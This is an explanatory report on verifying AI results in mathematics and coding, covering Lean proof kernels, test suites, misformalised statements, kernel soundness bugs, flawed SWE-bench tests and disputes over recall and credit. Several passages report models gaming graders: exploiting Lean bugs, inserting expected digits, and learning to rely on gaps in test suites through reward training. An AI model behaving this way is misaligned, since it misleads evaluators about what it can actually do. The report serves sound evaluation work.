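Strict checks also reject some good proofs. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Jason Rute notes that tools of this kind sometimes fail a proof over extremely minor differences in syntax. Eric Wieser adds that identical text can produce different things in different files. Comparator also rejects proofs that use Lean's compiler for a long calculation, which is much faster than using the kernel, because they add an axiom that the compiler's result is right. Many of these proofs are correct, but accepting them would mean trusting a far larger program than the kernel.

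### Execution tests

An execution test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its output, and often its running time, with what the task requires. For the shortest-path problem, the evaluator can generate random networks and find the expected distances with an older, slower algorithm such as Bellman–Ford. The evaluator should hide the inputs from the model, because a program can pass known tests by storing the answers. Fresh random inputs are safer than a fixed hidden set, which may leak once the benchmark is public.

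For some problems, the evaluator does not even need a second program. Suppose that every link has a positive length, that some route leads from the start s to every other point, and that the program returns a distance d(v) for each point v. The evaluator checks three conditions:

- d(s) = 0.
- For every link from u to v, d(v) is at most d(u) plus the length of the link.
- Every point v other than s has at least one incoming link, from some point u, for which d(v) is exactly d(u) plus the length of the link.

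The second condition ensures that no returned distance is too long. Along the true shortest route to v, d starts at zero and grows by at most the length of each link, so d(v) cannot exceed the length of the route. The third condition ensures that no distance is too short. Stepping back from v along the exact links lowers d at every step, so the walk cannot visit a point twice and must end at s. The walk traces a route of length d(v), so the shortest route cannot be longer than d(v). Together, the conditions prove that every distance is correct, and checking them takes one pass over the links.

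This settles whether the program works on one network. But the evaluator wants to know whether it works on all networks, and no finite number of runs can prove that.

### Running-time limits

A time limit is meant to enforce an efficiency class, which is a bound on how fast the number of steps may grow with the size of the input. On a dense network of 1,000 points, Dijkstra's algorithm takes a million steps, or a tenth of a second at ten million steps per second. Bellman–Ford may need a billion steps, or 100 seconds, so a five-second limit separates the two. On 50 points, both finish in about a hundredth of a second or less, so the test needs large inputs.

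The tests also need difficult networks. Bellman–Ford goes through all the links in rounds, and a common version stops as soon as a round changes nothing. On random dense networks, the shortest routes usually have few links, so this version stops after a few rounds and may well stay within the limit. To reveal how slow it can be, the evaluator can build a network in which the shortest route to the last point runs through all the others. If the program examines the links in an unlucky order, each round settles only one more point.

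Time limits are too crude to separate methods whose running times grow at similar rates. When the number of points doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, an N² method does 4 times as much work and an N² log N method about 4.4 times as much. Differences in programming language, memory use and coding style can easily hide this gap. A tight limit will also reject some programs that use the right method but run slowly for other reasons.

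### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a program gives wrong output on a fraction p of inputs, and that the evaluator draws n test inputs independently at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the program passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. The chance falls to about 5% with 300 tests and about 0.004% with 1,000. If the program is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, it has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests. To catch a fault with 95% probability, an evaluator needs about 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the program is wrong.

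A program with this fault has a 0.37 chance of passing all hundred tests. The share of passing programs that are faulty is a different number. If half of all submitted programs have this fault and the other half are correct, about 27% of those that pass are faulty.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs that matter. Many shortest-path programs start by setting every unknown distance to a huge number that stands for infinity. If that number is one billion, the program fails on any network with a true distance above one billion. If the test networks have 1,000 points and links no longer than 100, every shortest route is shorter than 100,000, so p is zero and the program passes however many tests the evaluator runs. Good test suites therefore add extreme cases by hand.

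A formal proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out. De Moura (2026, *Lean*), Lean's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean. After the translation passed the library's test suite, the system proved that the code was correct for every possible input.

Proofs that a program is correct usually don't cover its running time. The proof checker Lean treats two functions as equal if they always give the same output for the same input, however long each takes to compute. To prove that an algorithm takes at most N² steps on an input of size N, someone has to define what counts as a step and include the step count in the statement to be proved. A timed test is cruder but much easier to set up.

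### Four graders compared

Besides proof kernels and test suites, evaluators commonly use answer keys and model judges. A model judge is a language model used to grade answers.

| Grader | What it accepts wrongly | What it rejects wrongly | What research it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A right final answer from a guess or a faulty argument | A right answer in an unexpected form, or one that contradicts an error in the key | Questions with a short answer that someone already knows |
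| Model judge | A fluent argument with a hidden gap | A correct argument that is unusual or badly written | Almost anything in writing |
| Test suite | A program that fails only on untested inputs | A correct program that is too slow or uses an unexpected output format | Algorithms, and objects that a program can check |
| Proof kernel | Almost nothing, provided that the formal statement is right | A correct argument that nobody has managed to formalise | Mathematics and programs that people can state in Lean |

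The graders with the widest coverage are generally the least reliable. An answer key is an exception, since it covers little and still accepts faulty reasoning. *Formal Conjectures* criticizes benchmarks that check only a final number for accepting faulty reasoning. A model judge can examine the reasoning, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, particularly if both come from the same developer.

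Human referees can replace a model judge for proofs in ordinary language. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the First Proof project used a pool of thirty referees to review 39 submissions. The referees could ask for revisions or comment on novelty, which a kernel cannot do. But their judgements were partly subjective, and every new system needs a new round of review.

Wrong acceptances matter more when a system makes many attempts. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and a model submits 100 wrong answers to the same problem. If the errors are independent, the grader rejects all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An evaluator who counts the problem as solved after one acceptance therefore has about a 63% chance of being misled. A proof kernel is much better suited to repeated attempts, because resubmitting a wrong proof does not make the kernel more likely to accept it.

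Wrong rejections, by contrast, make a model look weaker than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability because of the effort needed to formalise an argument. Purpose-built checks can also reject correct answers. In July 2026, *FrontierMath: Open Problems* removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

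Evaluators can combine graders so that one catches errors another misses. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a model could pass the numerical check on a formula by writing the digits of the expected value into it, so a model judge checks for such tricks. This catches some false answers that the numerical check would accept, but the result also depends on the model judge's output.

### The same signal in training

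Proof checking takes so little compute that it is useful for training as well as for evaluation. Reinforcement learning needs rewards for far more attempts than people could grade. With a proof checker, the developer can have a model write many attempted proofs of the same statement, give each a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 otherwise, and adjust the model to make proofs like the accepted ones more likely. This doesn't require human proofs, so the training problems can include statements that nobody has proved.

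The introduction to *Creator of Lean*, The Peterman Post's interview with Leonardo de Moura, compares proving theorems to a game in which Lean provides the rules. Working in Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Test suites can provide the same kind of feedback on programs.

When the reward is either 0 or 1 and a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves at least occasionally. With a test suite, giving credit for the share of tests passed can help, but a program that passes most of the tests may still use a method that cannot be repaired.

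Training also makes a grader's wrong acceptances more harmful. If a test suite has a gap and the model happens to write a program that exploits it, the reward makes similar programs more likely, and the model may learn to rely on the gap. An evaluator who uses the same suite will then see the score rise without a matching rise in ability.

Even with a perfect checker, this training makes it harder to tell where a proof came from. A model may find a proof by long search during training and store much of it in its weights. If the evaluator later asks for a proof of the same theorem, the model can produce it from memory, even though no person has written it down.

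## How can an answer that passes the check still be wrong?

A proof that Lean accepts can fail to establish the intended theorem if the formal statement is wrong or the checker has a bug. Test suites can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

A critic of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis objected that it relied on a trivially true condition, and that the kernel had checked only how the proof was assembled, not whether the argument held. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof, checking the assembly is checking the argument. The theorem has no extra assumptions, so if a sound kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whatever definitions the proof introduces. But the definitions in the statement matter, because if Lean's definition of the zeta function were wrong, the kernel would have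 certified a theorem about some other function.

### When the formal statement is wrong

*Formal Conjectures* has grown to 7,559 Lean statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations. The project sorts these by where the error arose. In a translation-level error, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it. An underspecified statement omits something experts take for granted. In a source-level error, the informal text itself does not say what its author intended.

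| Level | Type of error | Corrected cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a missing condition | 140 (48%) | A question about whether a certain graph exists fixed the graph's set of points in advance |
| Translation | Semantic: overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 (35%) | A growth limit of C × nᵈ also had to hold at n = 0 |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket |
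| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | A question about every N, which its author meant only for large N |
| Source | Reporting: the wording changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | "Equal to" in place of "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős problem 728 |

Translation errors make up 87% of the total, and a small one can make a theorem vacuously true. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then have been true because no such polynomial existed, and a prover could have proved it without the intended mathematics. The corrected definition looks only at coefficients up to the degree.

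Lean's arithmetic causes a similar problem. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore become false in Lean, or much easier to prove.

Problem 728, the one mathematical error, comes from an online catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The task was, roughly, to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. Both a and b had to be larger than a fixed fraction of n. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so the problem as written has a trivial answer. The corrected version rules this out by limiting how far a + b may exceed n.

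### Finding bad statements by trying to prove them

A wrong statement is often much easier to settle than the intended one, so attempts to settle it can reveal the error. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and people inspect the results, most of which expose misformalisations. For example, if a prover disproves a special case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions must be wrong. For this reason, more than a third of the collection consists of simple supporting statements, such as checks that a new definition behaves as expected in easy cases.

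Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 changed the problem itself. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients, which cannot be factored into polynomials of lower degree. The original question was whether f(n) is "(k − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, which means that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. For degree 5, this means that no prime cubed divides f(n). Consider

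f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial cannot be factored. Any four consecutive whole numbers include two even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is always divisible by 8. Every value of f is therefore divisible by 8, which is 2³, so the answer for this polynomial is "no". A prover could submit this as a valid disproof, but it would show nothing about the question that interested Erdős. The revised problem requires that, for every prime p, at least one value of f is not divisible by pᵏ⁻². It also excludes degrees that are powers of two.

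Sometimes it is unclear whether a proof settled the intended problem. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, to prove the Lean version of Erdős problem 124. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement included an unintended extra condition, but the proof did not rely on it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says instead that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Both accounts could be right if the Lean statement differed from Erdős's question in more than one way.

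An unexpected proof is also a less reliable sign of a faulty formal statement than it once was. When provers could not solve open problems, a quick success almost certainly meant that the problem had been misstated. Since *Formal Conjectures* froze a sample of 100 open problems for comparing models, 17 of them have moved to the solved category, 13 with a formal proof. The maintainers therefore inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

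Inspection and automatic proof attempts also miss some errors. If a mistake leaves a statement about as hard as the original, provers will fail on both versions, so the failure doesn't reveal the mistake. The 291 corrected cases probably overrepresent errors that made a statement easy to prove or disprove.

### How bad statements affect scores

*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, none of them open problems. The audit gives an error rate, which the number of corrected cases does not. The auditors found 14 statements that did not match their informal sources, and they treat this as a minimum. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four could not be proved as written, which limited the highest possible score to 96%. Only the remaining three, which were weaker than intended, risked giving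 credit for too little.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five Lean problem sets. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them harmless. In 398 cases, the checks established that there was an error, such as a false statement or contradictory conditions. Half of these were in one benchmark, ProverBench, and came from the use of axioms. The versions overlap, so these figures do not give an error rate.

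Faulty statements can lower a score as well as raise it. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none to solving three, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to two. But the provers they tested did worse on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, in which people had repaired statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel out within one benchmark, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

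Even a few weak statements can account for most of a prover's successes when the other problems are hard. Suppose that 3 of 100 statements are too weak and that a prover solves all three. If it also solves 40 of the other 97, about 7% of its 43 successes are spurious. If it solves only one of the other 97, three of its four successes are spurious. An evaluator who uses open problems to test research ability is close to the second case.

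Language models can help screen statements but can't replace human reviewers. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using models to decide which statements experts should read first.

### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians expect this to be true, but nobody had proved it. The file contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so the disproof was invalid.

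skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and new versions of Lean followed. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic, and ordinary Lean code could not trigger it. But Comparator gave no protection by itself, according to the notes to version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), because it relied on the same kernel.

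The false disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the independent kernel. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had been public for about a week. The file exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

This was one of several such bugs that summer. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator (Lean, 2026). Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included both July fixes and repaired three more soundness bugs. One of these affected Comparator unless the evaluator also used an external checker such as nanoda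 (Lean, 2026).

In September, the developers fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after searching for them with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in the software it runs on. The notes to version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe all three as relevant to proofs from untrusted sources, since triggering each one required deliberately constructed input. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

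### What independent kernels add

In June, before these discoveries, Lean (2026) had listed four kernels, written in three programming languages, and argued that disagreements between them expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss. The discoveries support this argument but also show its limits. In September, nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from one of the bugs, but accepted a false proof based on another. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not have the second bug. Lean4lean did share the July bug, because its developers had copied the relevant part of the official kernel's design.

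Independent kernels protect best against accidental errors. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one in 10,000 faulty proofs, and their errors were unrelated, only about one faulty proof in 100 million would pass both. They offer less protection against deliberate cheating, because one file can be built to exploit a known bug in each kernel, as the Collatz file did. An evaluator who relies on two kernels therefore needs current versions of both, and is better protected if their developers did not copy each other's code.

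Training can reward a model for exploiting a bug even if nobody intended this or was looking for bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. Because of this bug, a search command could report success although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began, Niels Voss writes that listing the axioms would have caught the problem. The bug was outside the kernel, but it shows that a model trained on accepted proofs can come to use a gap in the check.

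*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet between two people on whether more serious exploits will follow. One of them, Max, argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, so it would be silly to expect Lean to be an exception. The DeepSeek proofs partly support this, but they exploited a fairly simple fault that a stricter evaluation would have caught, so they do not show that a model will discover a kernel bug on its own during training.

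### Faulty test suites

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and its changes must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

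OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, although the task description never mentioned that name. A program that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description had left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

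The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, which one would expect to have more faulty tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

The audit found that many correct programs fail, but it did not count wrong programs that pass. It was poorly suited to finding them, because they are most common on problems that models seem to solve, and the auditors looked at problems that o3 often failed. So even where faulty tests lower a model's score, the programs that do pass may not be reliable. To estimate how many wrong programs pass, an evaluator would have to check a random sample of accepted programs with new tests or expert review.

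Tests that are too strict can also reward recall. If a test requires a name that the description does not give, a model that has seen the original solution has an advantage over one that works out its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1, so passing the test was evidence of memory at least as much as of programming ability.

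OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Overly strict tests were again among the main problems.

### Which errors can be repaired once for all

A kernel bug can in principle affect every Lean proof, but a single fix repairs the kernel for everyone, and evaluators can then recheck old proofs with the corrected version. Known cases of a model's proof benefiting from a bug in the checking software are rare compared with bad statements and faulty tests. Such cases may become more common as models get better at finding these bugs, but the same models also help developers find the bugs first.

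Most bad statements have to be repaired one at a time by someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Some common causes have general remedies. An automatic checker can flag every subtraction that might stop at zero, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off a Lean feature that silently adds a variable when the writer mistypes a name. Neither measure would have caught the missing conditions in problems 728 and 978, because nothing in the Lean code was suspicious.

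Test suites also have to be repaired one problem at a time, and even a corrected suite may miss a fault. A correct formal statement, by contrast, can be used to grade any number of future proofs. The audits found flaws in a larger share of coding tasks than of Lean statements, but the shares are not directly comparable because the auditors selected their samples differently and counted different kinds of flaw.

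Supporters of formal benchmarks can reply that people can find and correct errors in a public statement. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and anyone can read it, test it or try to disprove it. Once someone corrects it, every later attempt benefits. If the statement is public before anyone announces a proof, the prover also cannot adjust it to fit the result. This helped in 2026, when Lean proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both against statements already in *Formal Conjectures*. Rute had proposed publishing such target statements for many open problems. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer replied that Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had by then been thoroughly checked.

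The reply is strongest for famous problems. Timothy Chow argued in that discussion that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a little-known lemma in a new paper. Corrections also don't reach every copy. The school-competition benchmark miniF2F has at least five widely used versions, and researchers often don't specify which one they used. *Formal Conjectures* deliberately leaves errors in its frozen releases to keep scores comparable, and corrects them only in later versions.

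Publishing a test suite creates a further problem because it exposes the hidden tests, and models may then train on them along with the original solutions. A formal statement, by contrast, can be public without revealing its proof.

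## Does a correct proof show that the model did not recall it?

A correct proof does not show whether the model worked it out or remembered it from a journal, because a proof checker examines only the finished proof. Evaluators can try to avoid this problem by asking only questions that nobody has answered, but it is often hard to know whether a question has been answered. Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of which had published answers while a public list still described them as open.

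### Ten problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom began the list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" is a weak label on this list, meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

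In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing references that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, but other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim, as The Decoder reports.

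Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 supplied references, so the false claim of novelty came from the people who announced the result. Finding the papers was useful because Bloom's list had missed them.

### A study of 700 open-listed problems

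From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the list then described as open. Google DeepMind built Aletheia on its Gemini Deep Think model, with a component that checks proofs in ordinary language. This component passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, narrowed these to 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely.

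The graders could not reach a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 relied on a misreading or a faulty wording of the problem, which often made it trivial. The other 13, or 6.5% of the 200, addressed the question Erdős intended.

| What the team concluded | Problems | Number |
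|---|---|---|
| Aletheia found the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Aletheia found the first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
| Aletheia found a solution, and the team later found an earlier one in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. None of the drop came from mathematical errors. This final stage, in which they also checked whether each answer addressed the intended problem, took the most time and effort.

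Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five remaining results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of graduate exercises. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. The solution to problem 1051 is the best candidate for an original argument. It uses a classical technique, but the team could not identify an earlier proof that had obviously inspired it. They call their count of new results an upper bound, and think it highly plausible that people had found all five solutions before and considered them too minor to publish.

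### Problems 397 and 1089

Problem 397 concerns the numbers C(m) = (2m)!/(m!)², which count the ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal when all the values of m are different. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards,

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

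If k = 3, the left side is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) and the right side is C(2) × C(6) × C(49). Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), the left side is 20 × 70 × 3.96 × C(49), and the right side is 6 × 924 × C(49). Both equal 5,544 × C(49).

A combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and the proving system Aristotle later produced the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone had called that question "too easy" in an online discussion of the test. The models may have seen a solution in training, or they may have found the identity by doing the algebra, and the identity is equally correct in both cases.

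Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked whether this number, divided by dⁿ⁻¹, approaches a limit as d grows. For n = 3, the answer depends on the size of the largest set of points with only two distances between them. Aletheia used an upper bound of (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 points from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, and constructed a set of (d + 1)d/2 points. Both expressions approach 1/2 when divided by d², so the limit is 1/2. The same method gives a limit of 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2.

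The team eventually found that Bannai and Bannai had answered the question in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. According to its log, Aletheia never opened that paper, so the team classified the answer as an independent rediscovery. But the 1983 sequel appears many times in the log, and the two papers have very similar titles and author lists. Feng and colleagues therefore think Aletheia very likely reproduced the 1981 result from its training.

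The evidence for problem 659 points somewhat against recall. Adam Sheffer published essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, but his argument omits a case that a full solution needs. Aletheia's proof covers that case, so the model cannot have copied the whole proof from the post, though it could have learned the rest there.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for reproducing knowledge from pretraining without attribution. They searched Aletheia's logs to make sure that it had not taken the rediscovered solutions directly from the earlier publications. Such a search can catch an agent that opens a paper during the task, but it cannot show whether the model had already learned the solution in training, either from the original publication or from a later text that repeated it.

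Another internal model proved a stronger version of problem 75, and the team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper. They had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it.

The solution to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with D. J. Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. Aletheia's answer went through their argument and named the paper only in its last line. Without that line, the proof would have been just as correct, but readers would have had less reason to look for a source. People on social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving this problem, until the DeepMind team pointed out the earlier theorem.

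Feng and colleagues state that formal verification cannot help with plagiarism, with finding earlier solutions, or with problems that do not express what Erdős meant. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, but no record of how the prover arrived at them.

### Translating a remembered proof into Lean

A model that proves a known theorem in Lean may only be doing autoformalisation, working from a proof in its memory instead of one in the prompt. Suppose it has memorised the proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, including the key choice of N = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1. To write this in a form that Lean accepts, it still has to find the relevant theorems in Mathlib and show that 4p₁p₂…pₙ is at least 1, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would be negative. It must also prove, one factor at a time, that a product of numbers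 with remainder 1 has remainder 1.

Translating a recalled proof into Lean can take many failed attempts. Success is good evidence that the model can write Lean, but poor evidence that it could have thought of the proof itself. An evaluator testing mathematical invention could easily mistake the first ability for the second, particularly if the Lean file is long and full of technical steps that appear in no textbook.

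Testing a model on a theorem that nobody has formalised does not rule out recall. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in Lean, so for most known theorems the training data could contain an ordinary proof but no formal one. The model would have no Lean proof to copy, but it could still recall the argument from the ordinary proof.

One model can find a proof and another can formalise it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running an unreleased model found the company's proof about fluid flow in roughly 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising the proof in Lean and verifying it. A public dispute soon began over where the first model's ideas came from.

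### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's proof shows that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been privately pursuing the same approach together. On 15 August 2026, they obtained a result of this kind for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later linked to the pair.

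Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports two reasons for Buckmaster's suspicion. He knew of almost nobody else working with smooth forces, and he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says the company told him the model did not look up user data, but left his question about training unanswered. He also wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used", and said he was not accusing anyone.

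OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also pointed out that the two proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, its agents had found a breakdown without any outside force, whereas the pair's result needed one. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair were the first to prove the result with a force.

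Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared different, which Buckmaster disputes.

OpenAI soon gave a firmer denial. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company's statement to the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, so if the statement is accurate, the most valuable drafts did not reach the model. But Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year,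 and OpenAI's statement does not cover their earlier prompts. Live Science also notes that it is unclear what kind of Codex account Buckmaster used, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on his sessions.

The rumour may have helped even if no draft reached the model. A team that hears someone has solved a famous problem knows that a large effort may succeed. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw alone can prompt someone to set agents searching for it. OpenAI says it gave its agents all the official variants of the problem, with and without an outside force, so by its account the rumour affected the decision to try rather than the choice of method.

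The agents also had a legitimate source for some of their ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. So the proof was new, but an important part of the approach came from earlier human work, regardless of what happened to Buckmaster's drafts.

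### The dispute over Yang–Mills

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, i.e. that this part of particle physics has a sound mathematical definition, raised a different concern, which was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI had arranged for outside experts to verify the proof, explain it and check which earlier work it cited. In the experts' report of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that this was harder to settle than whether the formal proof was valid, which a computer could check. The theorem was slightly too weak at first, so the experts devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

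The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". In its statement, the committee does not name that work or accuse the model of copying. The citation could be missing whether the model recalled the work, read it during the task, or reached the same construction independently. But if the construction does rest on earlier work, as the committee believes, the proof is weaker evidence of the model's ability to invent than the problem's fame suggests.

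OpenAI's arrangement at least treated correctness and credit as separate questions and asked outsiders to judge both. In this case, people still had to assess credit after Lean had checked that the proof was valid.

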